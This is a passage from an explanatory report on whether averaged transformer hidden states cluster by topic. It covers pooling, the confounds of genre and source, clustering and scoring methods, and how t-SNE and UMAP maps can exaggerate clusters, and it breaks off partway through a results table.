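# Do transformer hidden states cluster by topic? Averaged text representations and what they show about document context

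## What is a sequence-level representation, and what would clustering by topic mean?

A sequence-level representation is a single vector, or list of numbers, that stands for a whole text inside a language model. The model computes a separate vector for every word or word fragment at every layer, so researchers who want one vector per text have to combine these, usually by averaging. When they do this for thousands of texts and group the averages that lie close together, the groups often seem to match subject areas, with legislation in one and drug leaflets in another. These groups appear even though the model learned only to predict missing or upcoming words, without subject labels.

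The pattern may not be due to topic. Legislation and drug leaflets differ in subject, but also in vocabulary, layout and source website, and an averaged representation could reflect any of these differences.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, called its embedding. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens' vectors, and a small neural network, which processes each token's vector on its own. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. LLaMA-7B, one of the two models in the blog post *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, has 32 layers, so a text of 500 tokens yields 16,000 hidden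 states, each made up of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, so whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also believe that much of a token's residual stream holds information about other tokens, which attention has brought in. This matters for averages because even the hidden state over the word "the" in a chemistry paper can hold information about chemistry.

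The kind of model determines which other tokens can contribute to a token's hidden state. In BERT and similar models, attention runs in both directions because the training task is to fill in blanked-out words, and the words on both sides help with that. GPT models are trained to predict the next token, so their attention runs only backwards, since access to later tokens would give away the answer. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls this left-to-right or causal language modelling. For example, in the sentence "The bank was steep and thick with reeds," BERT's hidden state over "bank" can reflect the reeds. In a GPT model, that hidden state depends only on "The bank", which is not enough to identify the kind of bank, however many layers the model has.

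Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, measured how much worse averaged representations are when tokens cannot use the text that follows them. They fed a causal model each text twice in a row, so every token in the second copy could attend to the whole first copy, and averaged the hidden states of the second copy. Scores on four sentence-similarity tests averaged 68.0. When they blocked attention from the second copy to the first, the average fell to 54.3.

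### One vector per text

There are two usual ways to get from many hidden states to one vector. Mean pooling averages the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of all $n$ tokens at one layer:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t$$

Last-token pooling keeps $h_n$ and discards the rest.

One reason to represent a text by its last token is that, in a causal model, only that token has access to the whole text. According to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), this is the most common choice for GPT-style models. But the model also predicts the next token from the last hidden state, so that state depends heavily on how the text happens to end. Ding and colleagues derive upper limits on how strongly a given input token can affect each kind of summary. The limit for the last token depends on the flow of information from the input token to the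 final position, and this flow can shrink quickly as layers accumulate, while the limit for the mean depends on the average flow to all positions.

Tests differ on how much the choice between mean pooling and last-token pooling matters. Ding and colleagues used pooled vectors from off-the-shelf models to match search queries to documents. On SciFact, one of their retrieval tests, mean pooling in Mistral-7B scored 42.1 out of 100 and last-token pooling scored 0.35. Agarwal (2026) found a far smaller gap in *PoolBench*, which compares 19 pooling rules on 17 properties of passages, such as academic tone or hedging, in three causal models. The score is the chance that a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the pooled vectors, ranks a passage with the property above one without it. The best rule, a two-level mean, scored 0.780 and the last token scored 0.764, but the gap was 0.04 to 0.11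 on properties of medium difficulty.

The results probably differ because a probe learns from labelled examples which directions to ignore, including those that concern only the next word. Clustering and raw similarity search don't use labels, so the retrieval result is probably the better guide to what happens when someone clusters last-token vectors without further processing.

Averaging does not always help, though. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B captions of 1,024 images and checked whether captions of similar images received similar vectors. The average over the prompt did only about as well as the best single tokens near its end. They attribute this to causal attention, under which the vectors of early tokens contain little information about the whole text and so dilute the average. Averages over the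 text the model then generated did much better, with an alignment score of 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the prompt average.

Averaging also loses information, because two texts can have the same mean while their hidden states spread around it differently. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) defines a score for this loss, from 0 to 1, that is high when two texts have similar means but different spreads. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the score averaged 0.396 for plain BERT and 0.018 for a version of BERT trained further as a text encoder. Mean pooling is therefore a much safer summary for models tuned as text encoders than for the plain language models whose clusters this report examines.

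A less common rule, max pooling, keeps the largest value in each dimension across all tokens. It suits signals that appear in only a few tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance themes in sentences and found that max pooling did best on two of the themes and the last token did best on the third. In a long document, topic is probably faint in any one token but present in most of them, and averaging helps with that kind of signal.

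### Why averaging brings out what the tokens share

Any hidden state can be written as the text's mean plus a remainder:

$$h_t = m + r_t$$

The remainders add up to zero by the definition of a mean. This is true of any list of vectors, so it isn't yet evidence about language. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses the same split and compares averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow part of a signal and removes the fast part. Much of a hidden state concerns the particular token, its position and what may follow it. This information changes from one token to the next and largely cancels in the average, while information about subject and tone changes slowly, if at all, and remains.

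To see how large the effect can be, suppose each hidden state is the sum of a component $s$, shared by all tokens in all texts on one topic, and noise that is independent across tokens. Let $s$ have length 1 and the noise at each token have length 5. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real model. We measure similarity by cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

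If we compare one token from each of two texts on the same topic, their noise vectors are unrelated, so they are almost at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. The tokens share only $s$, which makes their expected dot product 1. Each hidden state has a squared length of 1² + 5² = 26, so the expected similarity is about 1/26, or 0.04, and the two texts look almost unrelated when judged by single tokens.

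Averaging 100 tokens from each text leaves the shared component at length 1, because it is the same in every token. Averaging n tokens divides the length of independent noise by √n, so here it falls from 5 to 5/√100 = 0.5. The squared length of the average is then 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the similarity between the two texts rises to 1/1.25 = 0.8. If texts on another topic have a shared component at right angles to $s$, their similarity to these two stays near 0 before and after averaging. In that case, averaging widens the gap between same-topic and different-topic pairs from 0.04 to 0.8, with no change to the model.

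The real gain from averaging is smaller because the noise in real tokens is correlated. Neighbouring tokens belong to the same phrase, and attention builds each hidden state partly out of earlier ones. Der and colleagues cite Lubana and colleagues, who criticise standard analysis tools for treating token positions as independent. If the noise at any two tokens of a text has a correlation of 0.1, the similarity after 100 tokens is about 0.27 instead of 0.8, and it never rises above 0.29, however long the text is. Averaging can't remove noise that persists through the whole text, such as its recurring names or its author's habits.

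Averaging brings out any component that a text's hidden states share, including one that has nothing to do with topic. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) notes that all hidden states at a given layer tend to point partly in a common direction, whatever the text. Averaging brings out that direction more strongly in longer texts, so any two long texts come to look alike. Mitra and Kumar reproduced the effect with random vectors and no language model. The usual remedy is to subtract the mean over all texts before computing similarities, as *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) does for word vectors, following a 2018 proposal by Mu and Viswanath. Single tokens can also distort an average, especially the first, whose hidden state often has a much larger norm than the others.

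So what survives in the mean is everything that persists through a text, and topic is only one candidate.

### Topic, genre, source and domain

Van der Wees, Bisazza and colleagues (2015), in *What's in a Domain?*, define topic as the general subject of a document, which can be broad, such as sports, or narrower, such as tennis. Genre is the kind of text, such as an exam question or a newspaper editorial, and covers its purpose, style and form. Source is where the text came from, such as the European Medicines Agency website. Domain is a looser term. For example, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, note that "medical text" may refer to research papers or to conversations between doctors and patients.

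Topic and genre can vary independently. Van der Wees and colleagues collected news articles together with readers' comments on them. An article about the contestants in the TV show *Arab Idol* and an irate comment about the language one of them sang in share a topic but differ in genre. Their translation system scored 3.9 points lower on comments than on articles on the standard BLEU scale, while scores for different topics differed by 0.6 points on average. Topic and genre are also nearly unrelated on the web at large. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a large web crawl into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats, a notion close to genre. The normalised mutual information between the two labels was about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means they are independent and 1 means each determines the other.

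Many test collections don't separate topic from genre and source. The corpus that Aharoni and Goldberg used has five "domains": film subtitles, European Union legislation, documents from the European Medicines Agency, translations of the Koran, and software manuals with related files. Subtitles are a genre with no particular topic, while the Koran is a topic, a genre and a source. Clusters that match these five labels could therefore reflect any of the three properties. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls "domain" an overloaded term.

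Even with shared guidelines, people often disagree about the topic of a short text. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 9,124 sentences by genre and topic, and did the same for passages of five sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on genre was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for passages. Agreement on topic was 0.52 for both when there were ten broad topics, but only 0.38 for passages when there were a hundred finer ones. We therefore shouldn't expect clusters to match topic labels perfectly, at least for short texts.

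### Topic models and sparse autoencoders

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003, defines topics from word counts instead of human labels. In LDA, a topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. One topic might give high probability to "patient" and "dose", another to "court" and "appeal". A document is a mixture of topics, say 70 per cent of the first and 30 per cent of the second. The model treats each word as the result of two random draws, first a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic, so the probability of word $w$ in document $d$ is $\sum_k \theta_{d,k}\,\phi_{k,w}$, where $\theta_{d,k}$ is the share of topic $k$ in the document and $\phi_{k,w}$ is the probability of the word under that topic. Fitting the model means finding the topics and mixtures that best account for the words in a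 collection of documents. LDA is a useful baseline because it uses no word order and no information about language beyond those documents. If it produces the same groups as clustering a transformer's hidden states, shared vocabulary may be enough to explain them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that translates a hidden state $x$ into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from the few that are active. In the version that Der and colleagues use, the encoder computes $W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$ and sets all but the largest values to zero. The decoder then multiplies the resulting values $z$ by a second matrix to get $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts the matrices to make the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ small. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, whose hidden states have 3,584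 numbers, have 32,768 features, of which about 128 are active at a time. Because so few features can be active, each tends to respond to something recognisable, and researchers name it by looking at the texts where it is strongest. Some features respond to a single word, while one of Der and colleagues' features responds to neuroscience and brain anatomy vocabulary throughout an answer. They also train SAEs on averaged hidden states to find more of these broad features. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, set up a version of LDA for continuous vectors and derive the SAE's training objective from it, with features as the topics.

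### Three different claims

"Hidden states cluster by topic" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

One meaning of clustering is that the texts' averaged representations form groups, with gaps or sparser regions between them. This is a claim about geometry, so it doesn't depend on labels. The groups could form for reasons unrelated to topic, for example if half the texts were in French.

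Clustering by topic can also mean that the groups match topics, so that you can tell what a text is about from its group. Testing this requires topic labels and some control for genre and source, which vary along with topic in a corpus that includes both subtitles and legislation. Even a real match can be weak evidence about what the model has computed, because averages of plain word embeddings, taken before the first layer, will also separate court rulings from recipes by their different words.

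The last is that the model represents topic, meaning that its hidden states hold information about the subject of the whole text, beyond the words at hand, in a form that later computation can use. Clusters are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If texts on medical law were spread evenly between medicine and law, there would be no separate groups to find, even if every hidden state recorded the mixture exactly. And even when an outside observer can read information from the hidden states, the model may not use it. Agarwal's benchmark gives an example, though for properties such as tone rather than topics. Agarwal tested whether a probe could detect each property, and also added the corresponding direction to the hidden states while the model was writing to see whether the property became more common in the output. For most properties the change was close to zero, even with the pooling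 rules that scored highest on detection.

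## How are clusters found, scored and drawn?

A clustering algorithm takes a list of vectors, here one per text, and divides the texts into groups without using any labels. Researchers who study hidden states have used k-means, Gaussian mixtures and density-peak clustering, among others. These methods define a cluster differently, so they can divide the same texts into different groups.

### Finding clusters

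K-means needs the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. It starts with $k$ provisional centres, often $k$ texts picked at random. Each text joins the nearest centre, each centre moves to the mean of the texts that joined it, and the two steps repeat until no text changes cluster. For example, suppose the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 are clustered with starting centres at 1 and 2. At first only the number 1 joins the lower centre. The other five join the upper centre, which moves to their mean, 7.6. Now 2 and 3 are closer to the lower centre, so they switch. The centres move to 2 and 11 and stay there.

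No round can increase the total squared distance between the texts and their centres, so the procedure always stops. It can stop at a poor solution, so people usually run it from several starting points and keep the best result. The border between two k-means clusters is the flat surface halfway between their centres, so k-means can't recover a group that curves around another one. It may also cut a large, spread-out group into pieces. K-means returns $k$ clusters from any data, including random noise, so getting eight clusters after asking for eight is no evidence that the texts form eight groups.

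A Gaussian mixture model treats the texts as random draws from $k$ bell-shaped clouds. Cloud $j$ has a centre $\mu_j$, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$ that sets its width in each direction, and a weight $\pi_j$, the share of texts that come from it. The density of texts at a point $x$ is then

$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

The fitting algorithm alternates between two steps, much as k-means does. It first holds the clouds fixed and computes the probability that each text came from each cloud. It then holds those probabilities fixed and re-estimates each cloud's centre, width and weight, counting a text with probability 0.7 of coming from that cloud as 0.7 of a text. The clouds can be long, tilted and unequal in size.

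Aharoni and Goldberg preferred Gaussian mixtures to k-means because of these graded memberships, since a sentence may draw on several domains. But a membership of 0.7 is the probability that the whole text came from one cluster, whereas a proportion of 0.7 in LDA means that 70 per cent of the text concerns one subject.

The flexible shapes require estimating many parameters. If hidden states have 4,096 numbers, one covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a few thousand texts can't determine that many. Researchers therefore reduce the vectors to fewer dimensions first or restrict the shapes of the clouds. They must also choose $k$. The fit to the training texts improves as $k$ increases, so the slides for UCLA's *CS145*, a data mining course, recommend fitting the model on part of the data and choosing the $k$ that gives the remaining data the highest likelihood.

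Density-peak clustering doesn't need $k$. It looks for places where texts lie closer together than they do in the surrounding area. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, applied it to the hidden states of exam questions. They first estimated the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of directions in which neighbouring points really vary. They then estimated the density at each point as

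$$\rho = \frac{k}{N V}$$

where $N$ is the number of points and $V$ is the volume of a ball that just reaches the point's $k$-th nearest neighbour. Here $k$ is a number of neighbours, which they set to 16. The intrinsic dimension matters because volume grows as the radius raised to the power of the dimension. A ball with a 10 per cent larger radius has 2.6 times the volume in 10 dimensions, but more than $10^{169}$ times the volume in 4,096.

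A point is a peak if it is denser than its 16 nearest neighbours and isn't among the 16 nearest neighbours of any denser point. Every other point joins the cluster of its nearest denser neighbour, so following these links from any point leads to a peak. Finally, the algorithm compares the density of each peak with that of the saddle, the densest point on the border with another cluster. It merges the two clusters if the difference isn't statistically significant.

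Clusters found this way can have any shape, and their number comes from the data. With solved examples in the prompt, Doimo and colleagues found 60 to 70 peaks in the earlier layers for questions from 57 subjects. But the test's threshold affects how many peaks are kept, and the density estimates need enough data. Doimo and colleagues note that these estimates are reliable up to about 15 to 20 dimensions, and they report intrinsic dimensions from 4 to 22.

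### Scoring clusters against labels

Once the texts are in clusters, the usual way to test whether the clusters match subjects is to count how many texts of each subject fall in each cluster. Suppose we have 100 texts each on law, medicine and chemistry, and an algorithm divides them like this:

| Cluster | Law | Medicine | Chemistry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 10 | 80 | 30 | 120 |
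| C | 0 | 10 | 70 | 80 |

Purity gives each cluster the label of its commonest subject and counts the texts that fit. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of texts in cluster $i$ on subject $j$, and $N$ is the total, then

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j n_{ij} = \frac{90 + 80 + 70}{300} = 0.80$$

Purity can't go below 1/3 here, because giving every text the same label would get a third of them right.

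Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much the cluster of a text tells us about its subject. The definition in the Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of clustering* divides the mutual information $I$ by the average of two entropies, which measure how varied the clusters and the subjects are:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I}{(H_{\text{clusters}} + H_{\text{subjects}})/2}, \qquad I = \sum_{i,j} \frac{n_{ij}}{N} \log \frac{N\, n_{ij}}{n_i\, n_j}$$

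Here $n_i$ is the size of cluster $i$ and $n_j$ is the number of texts on subject $j$. Each term compares the count in one cell of the table with the count expected by chance. For law texts in cluster A, the expected count is 100 × 100 / 300 = 33.3. The actual count is 2.7 times that, so the cell contributes 0.3 × log 2.7 = 0.298. Adding up all the cells gives $I$ = 0.560. The entropies are 1.085 for the clusters and 1.099 for the subjects, with a mean of 1.092, so NMI is 0.560 / 1.092 = 0.51.

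The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of texts. There are 44,850 possible pairs. In 10,150 of them, the two texts share both a cluster and a subject, and in 24,900 they share neither. Clusters and subjects therefore agree about 35,050 pairs, or 78 per cent. This share is the plain Rand index, and it is misleadingly high, because most pairs would be apart under both groupings anyway. If we kept the sizes of the clusters but filled them at random, we would expect 24,849 agreements, or 55 per cent. The ARI subtracts this expected number from the top and the bottom of the fraction:

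$$\text{ARI} = \frac{35{,}050 - 24{,}849}{44{,}850 - 24{,}849} = 0.51$$

So the same clusters score 0.80 on one measure and 0.51 on the other two.

A worse problem with purity is that it rises as the number of clusters grows. Splitting a cluster can't lower it, because keeping the old label on each piece matches just as many texts, and relabeling a piece that has a different majority matches more. If the 300 texts are put into 150 random pairs, both texts will have the same subject in about a third of the pairs, and in the rest one of the two will match the label. The expected purity is 0.67, although the clusters contain no information about subject. With one text per cluster, purity is exactly 1.

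We therefore can't compare a purity of 0.80 from three clusters with a purity of 0.85 from thirty. For example, when Aharoni and Goldberg grouped RoBERTa-large's sentence vectors from the same five domains into 5, 10 and 15 clusters, purity went from 80.6 to 89.0 and then 89.9 per cent, but some of that rise could come from the extra clusters alone.

The Stanford NLP Group recommends NMI for comparing different numbers of clusters, because the entropy of the clusters grows with their number and lowers the score. The correction is only partial, since with one text per cluster the NMI in our example is still 0.32, while the ARI is 0. The ARI is the safest of these scores when the number of clusters varies, though it falls when an algorithm splits medicine into cardiology and oncology, even if the split is sensible.

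### Silhouettes and linear probes

The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are, and it needs no subject labels. For each text, let $a$ be its average distance to the other texts in its cluster, and let $b$ be its average distance to the texts in the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

averaged over all texts. It is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, about 0 when a text is as far from its own cluster as from the next one, and negative when texts are closer to another cluster than to their own. One can also treat the subjects as if they were clusters and compute their silhouette, which then does use the labels.

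In a space with thousands of dimensions, real groups can have very low silhouettes. Suppose again that each hidden state is a topic component of length 1 plus independent noise of length 5, and that the components of different topics are at right angles. Single tokens from two texts are then about √50 = 7.07 apart if the texts share a topic and √52 = 7.21 apart if they don't, which gives a silhouette of 0.02. Averaging 100 tokens per text leaves the topic components unchanged but reduces the distances to 0.71 and 1.58, which raises the silhouette to 0.55. A low silhouette therefore shows that groups are close together compared with their spread, but they may still differ consistently.

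A linear probe tests something else, namely whether a flat boundary can separate the subjects. To build a probe for law, a researcher takes labelled texts and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$P(\text{law} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for law texts and low for others. The score is the probe's accuracy on texts that played no part in the fitting. This precaution is essential. When vectors have 4,096 numbers, a probe can nearly always fit 300 training texts perfectly, even if their labels are random.

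Probes can succeed where no clusters exist. If texts are spread evenly from medicine to law, and every text past the midpoint is labelled "law", a probe can classify them all correctly by putting its boundary at the midpoint, even though there is no gap there. Doimo and colleagues make this point about the letters of multiple-choice answers. A model may have every answer on the correct side of a boundary, but if many of them lie close to it, the answers needn't form distinct peaks.

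The two methods can also disagree because a probe learns to ignore large differences that affect clustering. If half the texts are in French, k-means with two clusters may well divide the collection by language, even when a probe identifies the legal texts perfectly. So although high probe accuracy is good evidence that the vectors contain information about topic, it is poor evidence that they cluster by topic.

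### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Most people see these clusters as coloured dots on a two-dimensional plot. Any method that reduces thousands of dimensions to two loses some information, and the common methods differ in what they lose.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the texts vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with most of the remaining variance, and so on. A PCA plot shows each text's position along the first two of these directions. No other projection onto a plane keeps more of the variance. Projection never lengthens distances, so texts are at least as far apart in the full space as they are in the plot. But texts that overlap in the plot may be far apart in directions it leaves out.

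A PCA plot of text vectors usually leaves out much of the variance. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) maps 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two principal components held 6.6 per cent of the variance, and the PCA plot showed no clear groups. The t-SNE and UMAP maps of the same vectors showed many separate groups of points that matched topics such as video games or mathematics.

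The aim of t-SNE is to keep neighbours together. For each text $i$, it turns the distances $d_{ij}$ to other texts into weights that add up to 1:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The user sets a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the algorithm adjusts each width $\sigma_i$ to match it. After making the weights symmetric, t-SNE computes similar weights $q_{ij}$ from distances on the map and moves the points to reduce

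$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Two texts add a lot to this sum if they are neighbours in the full space ($p$ is large) but far apart on the map ($q$ is small). If they are far apart in the full space, $p$ is close to 0, and their exact distance on the map hardly matters.

UMAP also starts from neighbours, linking each text to its nearest ones. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) gives the weight of a link as $\exp(-\max(0, d_{ij} - \rho_i)/\sigma_i)$. Here $\rho_i$ is the distance from text $i$ to its nearest neighbour, so that neighbour gets the full weight of 1 however far away it is. This fits an assumption in the documentation of umap-learn, the official software, that the data lie evenly on some curved surface. UMAP then pulls linked points together on the map and pushes others apart. According to de Bodt and colleagues, it pulls points together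 more strongly than t-SNE does, which makes its islands tighter and more pronounced.

UMAP's advantage over t-SNE in preserving the overall layout seems to come from its starting positions. Many users believe UMAP is better at this, and the blog post *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* gives that as its reason for choosing it. UMAP normally starts from a layout computed from the links, while t-SNE traditionally started at random. *Statistical embedding* (2021) summarises experiments in which Kobak and Linderman gave both methods the same kinds of start. Both preserved the overall layout badly with random starts and did equally well with informed ones. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) offers the explanation that the later steps make local adjustments, so they largely keep the overall arrangement they start with and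 can't recover one from a random start.

### Islands in structureless data

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) tested t-SNE on 500 points sampled from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions, so the data had no real groups. At a perplexity of 2, the map showed striking clumps, but at 30 the points were spread almost evenly. Because 2 is below the usual range of 5 to 50, a careful user would probably avoid this particular mistake.

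*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same number $C$ to all squared distances leaves the t-SNE map unchanged. This problem is harder to avoid because it holds at every perplexity. In the formula for $p_{j|i}$, adding $C$ multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. In the example of single tokens, squared distances were about 50 within a topic and 52 between topics. Subtracting 50 gives 0 and 2, which would mean perfectly tight groups with clear gaps. The silhouette rises from 0.02 to 1, but t-SNE draws the same map for both. In general, the paper proves that any well-clustered t-SNE map could have come from data with a silhouette as close to zero as you like.

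They also took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the distances by no more than about 1 per cent. Depending on the changes, t-SNE produced completely different maps, and UMAP was unstable on the same data. McInnes, Healy and Melville had warned in *UMAP* (2018), which introduced the method, that it can find structure in the noise of small samples, much as people see constellations among the stars.

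t-SNE can still be useful for text. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so a method that ignores such a constant can uncover groups that the noise was hiding, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. t-SNE also never receives the subject labels, so it can't make the islands match them. If we colour the dots by subject and each island has one colour, neighbours in the full space probably do tend to share a subject. But we can't infer from the white space around the islands that there are gaps between the subjects.

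The sharp edges can be especially misleading for texts that combine topics. De Bodt and colleagues note that in maps of human genetic data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between the two. A paper on medical law could likewise appear inside the law cluster or the medicine cluster, with no sign that it partly belongs to the other.

t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that exist. Arora, Hu and Kothari proved in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) that it displays clusters if they are sufficiently well separated, under certain assumptions about the data. But Yang, Chen and Corander report in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) many datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE didn't show, even after they tried various settings.

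Bergam and colleagues produced such a failure on text. They took 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, represented by vectors from RoBERTa, and added 220 artificial points designed to disturb the neighbour weights. These points halved the silhouette of the five topics on the t-SNE map. In their simpler examples, such a point sits at the mean of the data, where it becomes the nearest neighbour of most other points. Short or generic texts near the middle of a real collection might have a similar effect, though Bergam and colleagues didn't test this. Adding 1,100 points far from the articles had no such effect, because t-SNE drew them as if they belonged with the rest.

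### Distances between islands

A t-SNE map that puts law next to politics and chemistry on the far side is only weak evidence that the model treats law and politics as related. Texts in separate groups on the map have almost no weight as neighbours, so moving a whole group barely changes the sum that t-SNE minimises.

Wattenberg and colleagues tested whether t-SNE preserves the distances between clusters, using three clouds of 50 points, one of them much farther away than the other two were from each other. The map showed the right arrangement at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clouds looked equally far apart. When they increased the clouds to 200 points each, none of the perplexities they tried gave the right arrangement. A cluster's size on the map is no better a guide to its original spread. When they mapped two clouds, one ten times as wide as the other, both came out about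 the same size, because t-SNE adjusts $\sigma_i$ to the local density.

Biologists, who use such maps to sort cells by gene activity, have argued about them most fiercely. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with those in the full data. The Jaccard distance between the two sets, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share nothing, averaged more than 0.7. At 0.7, the two sets share about 14 of the 30 neighbours. Chari and Pachter also ranked the cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the maps had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the full data. They concluded that the maps do more harm than good, even for exploration.

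To make their point, Chari and Pachter built a method that forces any data into the outline of an elephant. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better, on their two measures, which concern distances between and within cell types. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but argued that these were the wrong measures. They tested how well a cell's type could be predicted from its neighbours on the map. The predictions were more than 90 per cent accurate for t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62 per cent accurate for the elephant and for PCA. They also confirmed Chari and Pachter's finding that the maps preserve exact neighbours poorly, since no method kept as many as 40 per cent of a cell's ten nearest neighbours. So most of a cell's neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map are not its nearest neighbours in the original data,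 but they are usually of the same type as the cell.

The cell types in these datasets came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated cells of known type and got the same result.

Some of the disagreement remains. Chari and Pachter found that the map predicts a cell's type less well than the higher-dimensional data, while Lause and colleagues found it about equal or better. They used partly different datasets and numbers of neighbours. Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouettes on the maps than in the full data, and took this as a sign that distances in the full data are too noisy to be worth preserving. Given the proof by Bergam and colleagues, it is at least as good an explanation that the maps exaggerate how separate the clusters are. For a map of texts, it seems reasonable to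 trust which subjects share an island, but not how separate the islands look or where they are. Both sides agree that nobody should take measurements from the map itself.

### Checking a picture

The most important check is to compute the scores on the original vectors. If someone runs k-means on the two coordinates of a t-SNE map, the ARI and silhouette describe the map, including whatever t-SNE exaggerated. De Bodt and colleagues advise against any such analysis of two-dimensional maps. They are more open to clustering in a UMAP reduction to five or ten dimensions, which has given promising results, but think it needs more validation. They also suggest reporting how faithful a map is, for example with the share of nearest neighbours it preserves or, for PCA, the share of variance.

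It also helps to draw the map several times, with different random seeds and different settings for perplexity or the number of neighbours. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* partly did this after a reviewer questioned the stability of its UMAP plots. The main pattern, a separation between the outputs of attention and those of the small networks in each layer, appeared in every run, but other features changed. In three of the paper's six LLaMA plots, a few stray points squeezed everything else into a smaller area. On one map, two outliers from different texts practically overlapped, although their cosine similarity was only about 0.08. Repeating the runs exposes features that depend on chance but not distortions that the method produces every time, so it doesn't replace scores in the full space.

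To estimate chance scores, a researcher can keep the clusters, shuffle the subject labels among the texts and recompute the scores, perhaps a thousand times. For the table of 300 texts, shuffled labels give an average purity of about 0.37, an NMI below 0.01 and an ARI of 0, so the real scores of 0.80, 0.51 and 0.51 are far above chance. The same test works for a probe if the researcher refits it after each shuffle.

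To test whether there are gaps between the groups, which shuffling the labels can't show, one can generate random vectors from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors, then cluster and plot them in the same way. If the random vectors produce equally clear islands and equally high silhouette scores, the islands in the real data are not evidence of separate groups. Neither this test nor label shuffling can distinguish grouping by topic from grouping by genre or source.

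## Which experiments show clusters by subject, and in which layers?

In the founding experiment, Aharoni and Goldberg clustered single English sentences, 2,000 from each of five collections (film subtitles, European Union legislation, medicines documents, the Koran and software manuals). They averaged each sentence's hidden states at the last layer and fitted a Gaussian mixture to the averages, without using the names of the collections. With five clusters, BERT-base reached a purity of 87.66 per cent.

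### Sentences from five collections

Aharoni and Goldberg tested seven pretrained models, some of which read text in both directions and some of which are trained to predict words one after another. They also tested word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector whatever its context, and averaged the vectors of the words in each sentence. They fitted the mixtures both to the full vectors and to vectors that they had first shortened with PCA. The purities, in per cent, were:

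| Representation | 5 clusters, with PCA | 5 clusters, without PCA | 10 clusters, with PCA |
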